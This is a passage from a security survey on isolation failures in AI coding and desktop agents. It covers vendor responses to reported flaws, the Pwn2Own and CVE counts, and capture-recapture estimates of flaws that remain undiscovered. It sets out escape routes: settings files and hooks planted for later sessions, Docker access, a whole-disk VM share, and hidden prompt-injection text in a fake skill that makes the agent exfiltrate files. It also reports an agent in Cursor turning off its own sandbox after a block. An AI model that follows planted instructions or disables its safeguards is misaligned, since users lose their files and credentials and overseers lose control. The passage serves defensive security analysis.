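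Other products have had the same flaw. Cursor trusted commands built into the shell, some of which can change the environment that later commands depend on. The blogger danusminimus, who described the flaw in *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, reported it in August 2025. Cursor called the problem systemic the following month and released a fix in January 2026. Antigravity trusted a built-in file search, which passed the model's search pattern to another program without checking whether that program would read it as a command-line option. Lisichkin (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that a search could therefore run code even in Secure Mode. Google patched the flaw in late February 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

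A more robust design would skip the prompt for trusted commands but still run them in the sandbox. If the list of trusted commands included one by mistake, that command would run without a prompt, but the file and network limits would still apply. Some commands would fail in the sandbox and need an exception, so the design would still need a list of commands allowed to run outside it, though a much shorter one.

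### Background services within the agent's reach

A coding agent can get around limits on its own commands by sending requests to the computer's many background services, which carry them out with their own privileges. Designers missed this because they assumed that confining the agent's commands also confined everything the agent could cause. In the Docker Desktop escape, the agent sent Docker a request to start a container, which gave the agent access to the user's home folder even though its own process never wrote outside the workspace.

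The vendors could have anticipated this. *AI-Jail* (AkitaOnRails, 2026) calls the danger one of the classics of container security and points out that Docker's own documentation tells users to let only trusted people control the service. A profile that denies everything by default still has the problem if enabling network access also allows contact with Docker.

The fix is to require separate permission for each service an agent contacts. OpenAI told Lisichkin that Codex now blocks local sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate, unless the active settings allow a particular one. The developer of the sandbox tool AI-Jail likewise made Docker access optional, with an explicit warning. Developers whose tests need Docker will have to turn that access back on, and a warning may not stop them. Cohen and colleagues also list package managers, cloud tools, build services and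 local databases as possible routes out of the sandbox, so a denylist that covers only Docker would also be incomplete.

### Paths that the check and the write interpret differently

A vendor may correctly restrict an agent to writing only in its workspace but enforce the rule in the wrong place. In its GhostApproval tests, Wiz found that files could end up outside the workspace through links, because the designers assumed a file would end up at the location they checked.

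The boundary itself can also be wrong. Before version 0.39.0, Codex had a "bug in path configuration logic", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). Fogel explains that Codex decided where the model could write based on a working folder that the model itself had chosen. An attacker who steered the model could move the boundary. The extension for code editors had the same problem and needed its own update, to version 0.4.12, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532*. Cursor later fixed both kinds of error in version 3.0, after the disclosure of two flaws known as DuneSlide, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47155* (2026) lists.

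To repair these failures, the program should set the boundary from the folder the user opened, before the model can influence it. It should also follow every link to its destination before checking the path, and ensure that nothing can change the path between the check and the write. The operating system is better placed to do this than the agent's own program because it handles the write.

### Settings files that did not exist yet

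Claude Code's Linux sandbox was supposed to stop commands from changing the project's settings, which can define hooks. It made the settings file read-only at startup, but only if the file already existed. Most projects have no such file, and commands could write to the folder where it would go. Kalendarov and colleagues showed that a sandboxed command could create the file and add a hook, which Claude Code would run on the host in the next session. They reported the flaw (CVE-2026-25725, severity score 7.7) on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic released a fix 16 days later.

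Vendors can fix this by protecting the path whether or not the file exists, for instance with an empty placeholder, or by making the whole settings folder read-only. Kalendarov and colleagues also recommend asking the user before running hooks from a settings file that has just appeared.

Kalendarov and colleagues found a similar gap in Codex. If a project had no folder for Codex's settings, the agent's file-writing tool could create one without asking for approval. The new settings could switch off the sandbox in the next session, or name a notification command that Codex would run outside it. OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings needed approval. The researchers replied that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that their video showed no approval prompt when the folder was missing. OpenAI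 didn't answer. The researchers have the better argument about approval, because their video was evidence against OpenAI's claim about how the product behaves.

Protections can also be mistimed in other ways. According to the security company Aikido, Codex on Linux up to version 0.80.0 did not make sensitive folders read-only before its main sandbox rules took effect, so the folders could stay writable. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.81.0.

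The Gemini CLI flaws have different causes, although Cymulate groups its findings in all three products as configuration-based sandbox escape and attributes them to one root cause. Gemini CLI gave its container write access to the user's personal settings folder, so a command planted there would run in later sessions in any project. The same folder held the user's Google login token, which code in the container could read and send away. On Windows, Gemini CLI also looked in the project folder first for the program that starts the container, so a malicious program with the right name would run before any sandbox existed. Google needed to keep the settings folder out of the container and start the container program from its full path, because a placeholder file would fix none of these flaws.

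### What the vendors have fixed

The table lists Pillar's seven findings, with the Docker finding split by product, followed by Cymulate's.

| Product | Finding | Class | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Permissive macOS profile | Denylist | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit | No fix announced |
| Antigravity | Task list that runs on reopening | Project settings | Valid, but downgraded as hard to exploit | No fix announced |
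| Cursor | Python environment | Project settings | Accepted | Fixed |
| Cursor | Hooks in Claude Code's format | Project settings | Accepted | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git data under another name | Project settings | Accepted | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Git command on the safe list | Command names | Accepted; bounty paid | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Docker | Background service | Accepted | Fixed |
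| Codex | Docker | Background service | Informational; bounty paid | Blocked by default, according to OpenAI |
| Gemini CLI | Docker | Background service | Not a bug; documented risk | No fix announced |
| Claude Code | Missing settings file | Late protection | Accepted; bounty paid | Fixed in 2.1.2 |
| Codex | Missing settings folder | Late protection | Informational | Folder now read-only, according to OpenAI |
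| Gemini CLI | Exposed settings folder and login token | Project settings; exposed credentials | Receipt acknowledged | Unfixed in April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Planted program on Windows | Path lookup | Receipt acknowledged | Unfixed in April 2026 |

Only Cursor shipped a fix for the Docker flaw in response to the report. Pillar's overview marks the flaw as fixed without distinguishing among the three products, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* repeated this.

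Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, and Pillar's posts mention no later fix. Google may have changed the product without announcing it, so anyone who relies on Antigravity's sandbox would need to test the current version. It is unclear whether Google fixed the Gemini CLI flaws that Cymulate found before it withdrew the tool from consumers in June.

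The read-only settings folder that OpenAI now documents for Codex is close to what Cymulate asked for. A retest should start with a project that has no such folder, because that was the condition in the original report.

### Does an agent's reach include everything it writes?

Pillar argues that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. Four of the seven findings support this directly: the Python environment, the hooks, the renamed Git folder and the task list. In each case, the agent wrote files the sandbox allowed it to, and a program on the host ran them.

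The other three are more ordinary sandbox errors. Antigravity's profile permitted an operation that a stricter profile would have blocked. Codex ran a supposedly safe command outside the sandbox, so isolation had already failed by the time Fogel used the command to plant settings for later. In the Docker case, the agent got a more powerful program to act for it, which security researchers call a confused deputy problem. The Next Web reported that the researchers "never touched the sandbox itself", which is fair for the first four findings but misleading for Antigravity's permissive profile and Codex's safe list.

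Cymulate's Claude Code finding also fits the thesis, with Claude Code itself as the trusting program. But the thesis would not have helped Anthropic much, because Anthropic already knew the settings file was dangerous and had tried to protect it. The same was true of Cursor and Git's settings. Both companies needed to test their protections. Pillar's question about what the host trusts is more useful for task lists, Python environments and hooks in another product's format, which the vendors had apparently not recognised as ways to run code.

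Cohen and colleagues write that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". Taken literally, that standard would rule out every useful coding agent, because a coding agent exists to write code that someone will run later. A fairer test is whether a file the agent wrote runs without a decision that the user would recognise as running code. Users make such a decision when they start a program by hand, but not when they reopen a project or compare two versions of a file.

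The thesis also leaves out some serious cases. In GitSpawn and the Codex desktop flaw, the attacker's settings arrived with the project and the agent wrote nothing. Gemini CLI's login token was exposed to anyone who could read it. Restricting what the agent writes would not have helped in any of these cases. Pillar partly allows for this by advising vendors to track whether a file came from the user, the repository or the agent. Still, the program that reads the settings is usually the best place for the fix, because a check there works no matter who wrote the file.

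Lisichkin concludes more broadly that a sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents. The seven findings are weak evidence for this, because none of them needed a kernel flaw. A virtual machine would have kept the agent away from macOS's Launch Services and, unless someone connected the virtual machine to it, from the host's Docker service. It would not have stopped the four escapes through project files if the editor on the host still read the same workspace. Cymulate's attacks on Gemini CLI, some of which began inside a container, needed no flaw in the container software, because the agent could write to folders that the container shared with the host.

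## How do the virtual machines and built-in browsers of desktop agents fail?

Most known failures occur in the connections vendors add to make a virtual machine or built-in browser useful. A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a process sandbox because it has its own kernel, and a program that breaks that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The hypervisor handles far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does, mostly from simulated disks and network cards, so it has fewer places for bugs. In principle, even an attacker who controls the whole guest (the system inside the virtual machine) can't reach the host.

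Cowork's virtual machine cannot be completely sealed, because to do office work Cowork has to read the user's documents, take commands from the desktop application and contact Anthropic's servers. It therefore needs shared folders, a control service on the host and a list of permitted network addresses. An attacker may be able to use any of these without breaking the hypervisor.

When a virtual machine shares a folder with the user's computer, a file placed in the folder on either side appears on the other, according to the documentation for crosvm, a program that runs virtual machines. An agent that damages files in a shared folder therefore damages the user's own copies. Cowork can limit the damage by attaching a folder as read-only or as writable without permission to delete, though it can also attach one as fully writable.

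It also matters whether a limit is enforced inside or outside the virtual machine. Anthropic describes six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest operating system's kernel and would still work if an attacker gained root (administrator) access inside the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it relied on the outer two.

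### SharedRoot and the whole-disk share

On 23 July 2026, Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from Cowork on the Mac. The company's principal security researcher, Oren Yomtov, connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without triggering a permission prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026).

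Cowork shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, with write permission, but only the guest's root account could access it. Each session ran as an ordinary user and could access only the connected folders. Only the guest's kernel therefore separated the agent from the rest of the disk, and that kernel had a known flaw in its networking code. Ordinary users can't normally reach this code, but Linux allowed the session to create a private network environment and act as its administrator, which was enough to reach the flaw and become root. As root, the agent had the same access to the Mac's files as the logged-in user, including private keys and cloud credentials.

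The hypervisor worked as designed throughout. Anthropic wrote in its May post that the virtual machine could access only the workspace and Claude's settings folder. The whole-disk share made this untrue for anyone who became root. But Anthropic was describing the first version of Cowork and may have added the share later.

Anthropic issued no fix for SharedRoot in Cowork, although a fix exists for the kernel flaw in Linux. News coverage is inconsistent on this point. The Hacker News reported both that 500,000 users were affected before a patch and that Anthropic closed the report as informative without issuing a fix, and 9to5Mac repeated the claim about a patch. "Patched" probably refers to a later Cowork update that avoids the local escape by running sessions in the cloud by default. Users who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden their settings, according to The Next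 Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

According to Techzine, the figure of 500,000 is Accomplish AI's own estimate of how many Mac users were running local sessions before the update, not a count of victims. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no confirmed cases of attackers using SharedRoot.

Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that the flaw was in Linux and that adopting the Linux fix would solve it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026). Yomtov replied that the same part of Linux regularly produces flaws of this kind, so a product that depends on it is always vulnerable to the next one. The kernel fix also takes time to reach the copy of Linux that Cowork uses.

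Accomplish AI recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the whole-disk share read-only. A read-only share would stop an attacker from changing files but would still expose every password and key on the disk. Sharing less is feasible, at least for coding. The open-source virtual machine ccvm, built for coding agents, shares only the current working folder.

### Armadin's attack from the host

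Researchers at Armadin, a security company led by Mandiant's founder Kevin Mandia, started with code already running on a Windows computer and tried to get into Cowork's virtual machine. They wanted root access and an unrestricted network connection there. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how they did it.

A Windows service controls Cowork's virtual machine and takes commands only from programs with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin couldn't forge the signature, so it got Anthropic's signed program to load a malicious library. This worked because the program looked for a standard Windows library in its own folder before trying the system's copy. Armadin's code then ran inside a program the service trusted. Gemini CLI had a similar flaw, because it looked in the project folder for the program that starts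 its container.

The service gave that program too much control. One setting let the caller run a command as any existing user of the virtual machine, including root, and another let it replace the list of permitted domains. The service also relied on each caller to stay within its own session. Armadin used both settings in one request to escape the session's inner sandbox and send the virtual machine's password file to an outside server.

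In SiliconANGLE's account, Armadin's code went from the host into the virtual machine and never came back out, although the article calls this a full sandbox escape. An attacker who can run programs as the user can already read the user's documents, so the virtual machine mainly gives the attacker a place to hide. Anthropic tells administrators that security software on the host can't inspect the virtual machine and that its audit logs don't record Cowork activity. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this is no substitute for live monitoring. Malware with root access and an open network connection could do a lot inside the virtual machine before anyone noticed.

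Armadin reported the attack to Anthropic on 20 March 2026. Anthropic declined the report on 24 March because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host, and Armadin published its findings on 1 July. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which also removes the control service.

Capsem's *Virtualization Security*, the documentation of another open-source virtual machine for agents, takes the same position as Anthropic. It treats the guest as hostile and programs on the host as trusted, since a malicious program on the host already has the user's privileges. But another Cowork flaw that also required a malicious program on the host did receive a CVE. According to Rapid7, Cowork on the Mac checked that the virtual machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker, but did not check its contents. A program running as the user could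 alter the image, and Cowork would then run the altered system every time it started.

Control services are more dangerous when an attacker can contact them from a web page. Until 31 March 2026, a hostile page open in the browser of Cursor's cloud agent could connect to a control service inside the agent's container that required no authentication. The page could then run code in the session and access its files and credentials, including GitHub tokens. Cursor fixed this by requiring authentication, according to Rapid7. The attack didn't reach the user's computer, but the stolen tokens could give access to the user's private code.

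### PromptArmor and the permitted address

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor, a security firm that monitors companies' AI suppliers, showed that files could leave Cowork's virtual machine without any flaw in the virtual machine itself. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that poses as a skill, a file that teaches Claude how to do a task. The document contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. When the user asks Claude to analyse the files, Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file to the attacker's Anthropic account without Cowork asking for approval. That file contains financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

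Cowork blocked almost all network addresses but allowed Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. The hidden instructions included an API key, which identifies the Anthropic account a request belongs to. Cowork's proxy let the file through because it was going to Anthropic's address, and did not check whose account would receive it. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called this a creative workaround.

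PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku. In a second test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records by the same route after a user uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how often.

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, had already reported the weakness in an earlier Claude product in October 2025, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic first advised Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions and keep sensitive files away from the agent. After PromptArmor's report, the company said it would update the virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

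By May, Anthropic had described a fix for an attack that matches PromptArmor's, though it did not name the firm. A proxy inside the virtual machine now lets requests through to Anthropic only if they carry that session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers because requests from Cowork look like any others there. The company also now recognizes that permitting a domain gives the agent access to every function available at that address, including file uploads to strangers' accounts.

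A list of allowed destinations can still stop simpler thefts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine setup steps, told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to mark it as malicious. A rule blocking unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the transfer, but not PromptArmor's attack, which used an address that Cowork couldn't block.

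Lists of addresses also do little when the agent has another way to send data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product, could send emails and Teams messages without asking the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how hidden instructions made the agent use those messages to get files out. The attack had a high success rate even against recent models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

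### EMBRACE and the built-in browsers

Many assistants now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web project or read what a page shows. In October 2026, Forever Security published EMBRACE, a study of the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. It tested them against three rules that ordinary browsers follow:

- a web page cannot run commands on the computer
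- a local file open in the browser cannot read the user's other files
- only the browser decides what the address bar shows

Each of the five products broke one of these rules, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex and Claude Desktop*. The vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make the browsers more useful to the agent.

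In a test by Forever, Cursor's agent tried to run a command hidden in a web page. The page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid the command behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked it, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Whether the attack works depends on the model, and it doesn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever reported it, but never replied to the researchers.

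Copilot broke the rule about the address bar by letting a page supply its own address and checking only that the text looked like a web address. Forever used this to show GitHub's login address above a fake sign-in form. The agent's list of open tabs also showed the false address, so a suspicious user who asked the agent about the page might well have received the wrong answer. GitHub fixed the flaw on 13 October, before Forever reported it.

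Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop let a page in the project folder read files across the disk and send them out. In Forever's test, a developer asks the assistant to set up a project, and the assistant offers a link to such a page. One click on the link exposed private keys and access tokens on Forever's test machine. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted local pages to the project folder, but the restriction did not cover web workers, which are scripts that a page can start in the background. Codex had no such restriction.

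OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July. Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports they received, citing the prompt that asks users whether they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, objects that everyone accepts the prompt because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted folder. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, the latest date for which Help Net Security gives a status. Weizman advises teams that use either tool to check the HTML files in every project they have marked as trusted.

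Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. Noma's report appears to describe SneakPeek, a flaw in the preview pane of Claude Code's desktop version, which Anthropic rated 8.7 out of 10. The preview blocked scripts in small HTML files. However, it saved files larger than 256 KB to disk and opened them without that protection, according to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*. A script in a large file could then read the developer's credentials and send them to an attacker.

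Anthropic's first patch stopped the script from reading files directly, but Noma got around it with a web worker, the same kind of background script that Forever used. Anthropic then released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*. This fix probably closed Forever's route in Claude Desktop too, since Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still open. Unlike Forever's attack, Noma's needed no click, because the preview opened by itself when Claude read or edited the file. That might explain why Anthropic responded differently to the two reports, although in both cases the developer had chosen to work on a hostile project.

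Local previews were already risky before vendors built them into agents. In February 2026, OX Security reported that a malicious website could steal a developer's files through Live Server, a VS Code preview extension with more than 72 million downloads, while the extension ran in the background. OX had been trying to contact the maintainers since the previous summer and had received no answer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration*. With an agent, the developer may not have to open the preview, because the agent opens it or supplies the link.

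EMBRACE's three rules don't include the same-origin policy, which keeps websites from reading each other's data. The University of Washington explains that this policy lets someone open an unsafe site in one tab and use their bank in another. An agent that can read both tabs might carry information between them. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that seven full browsers with built-in agents handled this problem in very different ways. Trail of Bits attacked several such browsers and caused data to leak between sites (*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, 2026). A coding assistant would run the same risk if its built-in browser were logged in to the user's accounts.

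An attacker can also reach a desktop agent through an ordinary browser. Lyons, in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, describes a weakness in Dispatch, a feature for directing Claude Desktop. A browser extension that can control Dispatch can make Claude Desktop run code on the user's computer, or on another computer signed in to the same account. Anthropic has known about this since May 2026 and has not fixed it. The attack requires the user to have a malicious or hijacked extension with enough access, but it doesn't require a flaw in the browser.

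### Where the attacks start and what would stop them

For each attack, the table lists one change that would have stopped it as the researchers demonstrated it. Anthropic has made the change listed for PromptArmor's attack. The other changes follow from how the attacks worked, and the vendors' actual fixes may differ.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | One change that would have stopped it |
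|---|---|---|
| SharedRoot | Control of the agent inside the virtual machine | Share only the connected folders |
| Armadin | Code running on the host as the user | Have the control service refuse requests to run as root or change the network rules |
| PromptArmor | A document that the user uploads | Allow requests to Anthropic only with the session's own token |
| EMBRACE: Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop | A project that the user opens, and one click | Apply a folder limit to everything a page starts, including web workers |
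| EMBRACE: Cursor | A web page, and one approval | Keep the sandbox on after it blocks a command |
| EMBRACE: Copilot | A web page | Take the address from the browser's own records |

PromptArmor's attacker needs the least access to the computer, and PromptArmor tested the whole route from a hidden instruction to a stolen file. Yomtov's test of SharedRoot began with a message typed into the session. It showed that an agent under hostile instructions could escape, but not how often a hidden instruction would get the agent to try. Armadin's attacker needs the most access, so the attack is more useful for staying on a computer unnoticed than for breaking into it.

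Some attacks could have been stopped in more than one way, and some fixes would last longer than others. Updating the guest's kernel would also have stopped SharedRoot, but only until someone found another kernel flaw. Anthropic could have blocked Armadin's route by loading the Windows library only from the system's folder, but the control service would still have accepted commands from any other attacker who got code into a trusted program. The new proxy that Anthropic added to stop PromptArmor's attack runs inside the virtual machine, so an attacker who became root there might be able to bypass it.

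None of the changes in the table depends on the model recognising a hostile instruction. Most repair parts that the vendors built themselves, which is consistent with Anthropic's advice to be wary of custom components. SharedRoot fits that advice less neatly because the Linux kernel failed first, and outsiders have tested the kernel for far longer than anything in Cowork. Still, Cowork's own whole-disk share turned a flaw in the guest into access to the Mac.

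## How common are isolation failures, and what do the counts measure?

Researchers have found isolation failures in all of the best-known coding agents, but there is no good measure of how common they are. Most published figures count the flaws that one team found or one contest rewarded, with no record of how hard people searched or how often their attempts failed. Such counts can show that a kind of flaw is widespread, but buyers can't use them to work out which product is safest.

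### One team, 22 products and 81 reports

*Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman at the 2026 Black Hat Asia security conference, is one of the broadest surveys. It lists the flaws they had reported in 22 coding agents and related tools. Both speakers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. They sorted the flaws into command injection (an attacker's command runs because the agent's checks wrongly classify it as permitted), file-system flaws (the agent can change files that should be off limits) and sandbox escapes.

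| Class | Reports | CVEs | Share with a CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| File system | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Sandbox escape | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Total | 82 | 17 | 21% |

The totals are slightly inconsistent. The file-system reports for individual products add up to 42, not the stated 43, which would make the overall total 81. The closing slide gives the number of reports as "81+" because the researchers stopped counting. It also lists 18 CVEs, but the tables contain 17.

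Sandbox escapes were the least likely of the three classes to receive a CVE, although they sound like the most serious. Much of the gap comes from which vendors received the reports. All 13 escapes were in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI or Antigravity, and those five products also got only 5 CVEs for 35 reports (14%) in the other two classes. One more CVE for a sandbox escape would have closed the rest of the gap, so the table is little evidence that vendors take escapes less seriously.

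The classes also overlap. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman note that most of their command and file flaws would also let an agent escape a sandbox, because file tools and allowlisted commands usually run outside it. A product with no sandbox can't have a sandbox escape, so a vendor that adds a sandbox can have more reported flaws than a vendor that never tried.

The 81 reports also describe fewer than 81 different mistakes. The talk's main point was that the same bugs turned up in one product after another, and the tables support this well. The tables are less useful for estimating a failure rate, because they include only products in which the two researchers found something. They don't show how many other products the researchers tested without finding anything, or how long they spent on each.

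Other researchers count in different units. The programme entry for *Agent2Shell*, a CODE BLUE conference talk (2026), claims more than 20 demonstrations against Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. In each, the victim only opens a folder, starts the agent and clicks "Trust" at most once. Several demonstrations could exploit the same flaw, and some of those flaws could be among the 81, so the two figures should not be added together.

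### A count with a known denominator

ShellSieve, the denylist-testing tool in Rashidi's survey, comes closer to measuring a real failure rate because it tested a fixed set of 1,709 denylists from GitHub. Depending on the class of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, or roughly 1,180 to 1,685 lists.

The tool ran each bypass that its language model generated, so the result should contain few false alarms. It probably misses some fragile lists, because a list for which the tool found no bypass might still fail against one the model didn't generate.

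However, a denylist that someone can bypass doesn't necessarily leave its user exposed. Some of the lists on GitHub may belong to abandoned experiments, and others may be paired with a working sandbox, which would limit what a forbidden command could do. People who publish their settings may also not be typical. ShellSieve measured how many lists someone could bypass, and its count is good evidence against relying on a denylist alone.

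One sandbox design in Rashidi's survey reportedly intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its own evaluation. None of the survey's papers on isolation had tested its defence with the kind of search ShellSieve uses, so nobody knows what percentage the design would intercept under such a search.

Numbers can also change as people repeat them. Another paper in the survey reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. Rashidi found a search summary that credited the paper with a detailed breakdown adding up to 204 reports. He checked the paper's abstract, which gave the total of 290 but no breakdown.

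### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

The Berlin contest in May 2026 was the first Pwn2Own with a category for coding agents. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, set out what counted. An attack had to start from something an attacker could plausibly control, such as a web page or a repository, and reach the agent through a common use of the product. The rules excluded:

- jailbreaks and other model outputs that cross no security boundary
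- flaws that require an unsafe mode or one without permission checks
- misleading displays that have nothing to do with permission prompts

These exclusions make a win more meaningful, but they leave out some flaws that affect users. For example, the escape from Antigravity's sandbox worked only if the user had let commands run without approval, so it might not have qualified even if Antigravity had been a target.

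The table adds up the daily results from Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and counts successful attacks on already known flaws as collisions.

| Target | Attempts | New flaws | Collisions | Failures | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $205,000 |

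The organisers' accounts of the four Claude attempts differ on the target of one attempt and the number of collisions. Childs named Claude Desktop as the target of that attempt, but the advance schedule in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) listed Claude Code. Trend Micro mentioned only two collisions for Claude Code, apparently those with flaws that other contestants had already used, but the daily results record a collision for all four attempts.

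All four attacks on Claude worked on stage, although no contestant showed a new flaw. Anthropic already knew about the flaw used in at least one of them, so the absence of new flaws isn't necessarily a good result for the company.

### Why a contest is not a survey

Ten of the 11 attacks worked. Contestants spend weeks preparing and normally turn up only when they have an attack they expect to work, so the 91% success rate doesn't measure how often coding agents fail. The one failure is also hard to interpret. Le Duc Anh Vu of Viettel Cyber Security couldn't get an attack on Codex working in the time allowed, then broke Cursor the next day. The Codex flaw may have been real and the attack unreliable.

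Trend Micro says that the organisers had to choose among a record number of submissions, and that more contestants than expected then withdrew. According to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), the contest ran out of slots for the first time in 19 years, and some rejected entrants published their findings in revenge. So the 11 attempts are only part of what researchers had ready that month. Childs announced a limit of 80 entries for the October contest in Ireland.

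Prize money influences which products researchers test. Amazon's cloud business co-sponsored the Berlin contest, which let the organisers raise the reward for breaking Firecracker, its virtual machine software. Nvidia, another sponsor, added a category for its own products, according to TrendAI. At Berlin, Codex and Claude Code carried larger prizes than Cursor and drew more attempts, though their popularity might explain that just as well.

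A contest can undercount flaws too, because a team needs only one to win. Trend Micro reports that teams attacking Megatron Bridge, an Nvidia tool for converting AI models, had found many working attacks. If the same was true of the coding agents, the five new flaws shown on stage are a minimum. A survey would record every flaw each team found, and also the targets on which it found none.

### What collisions can reveal

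Collisions contain information about how many flaws remain. Biologists use a similar idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

As an invented example, suppose two teams test the same agent separately. The first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, and 5 flaws are on both lists. The first team has therefore found a third of the second team's flaws. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the flaws in the product, the first team has probably found about a third of those as well. Its 20 flaws would then be a third of the total:

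estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 different flaws (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough, since with 4 shared flaws instead of 5 the total would be 75, and with 6 it would be 50. It also depends on someone correctly deciding which reports describe the same flaw.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently. If they use similar methods, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose the agent really has 60 flaws, but both teams use similar AI tools that can find only the 25 easiest. The first team finds 20 of those 25 and the second finds 15. On average they will share 12:

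estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The formula's total includes only the flaws that the tools could find. The teams have now found 23 different flaws between them, so only 2 appear to remain, when there are really 37. This is a realistic worry because Orange Tsai of DEVCORE has warned that AI tools lead hackers to the same bugs. The estimate would instead be too high if the two teams had divided the product between them, because they would share few flaws even if they had found nearly all of them.

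The Berlin results can't be used in this formula because teams showed only what they needed to win. Still, all four attempts on Claude ended in collisions. This could be because few flaws remained that met the contest's rules, but it seems more likely that the teams had all searched in the same places, since Trend Micro describes their bugs as similar and researchers later reported other flaws in Claude Code that summer, including SneakPeek.

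Trend Micro says that the Codex bugs were similar too and that the general idea behind them was already known, but the judges accepted most of them as new. The judges would have recorded more collisions if they had defined "the same flaw" more broadly.

### Why CVE totals cannot rank products

CVE counts are a poor way to choose between agents. In Ashkenazi and Tsukerman's tables, the share of flaws that received a CVE varied widely from agent to agent, even though the same two people reported all of them.

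| Agent | Reports | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (Amazon) | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 5 | 0 |
| Cline, Crush, Kilo Code, Opencode and Roo Code combined | 8 | 7 |

The 57 reports on the six agents in the upper rows led to 6 CVEs, while the 8 reports on the five agents in the last row led to 7. Severity alone can't explain the difference, since the researchers found much the same bugs everywhere. They say most of the big vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs, and that not every vendor considered attacks through prompt injection severe.

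Only seven of the 17 CVEs in the tables were public, and they were for Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot in VS Code. The other ten were reserved, meaning that the number existed but the details were not yet public. Someone counting only this team's public CVEs would have found no flaws in Codex, although the team had reported ten.

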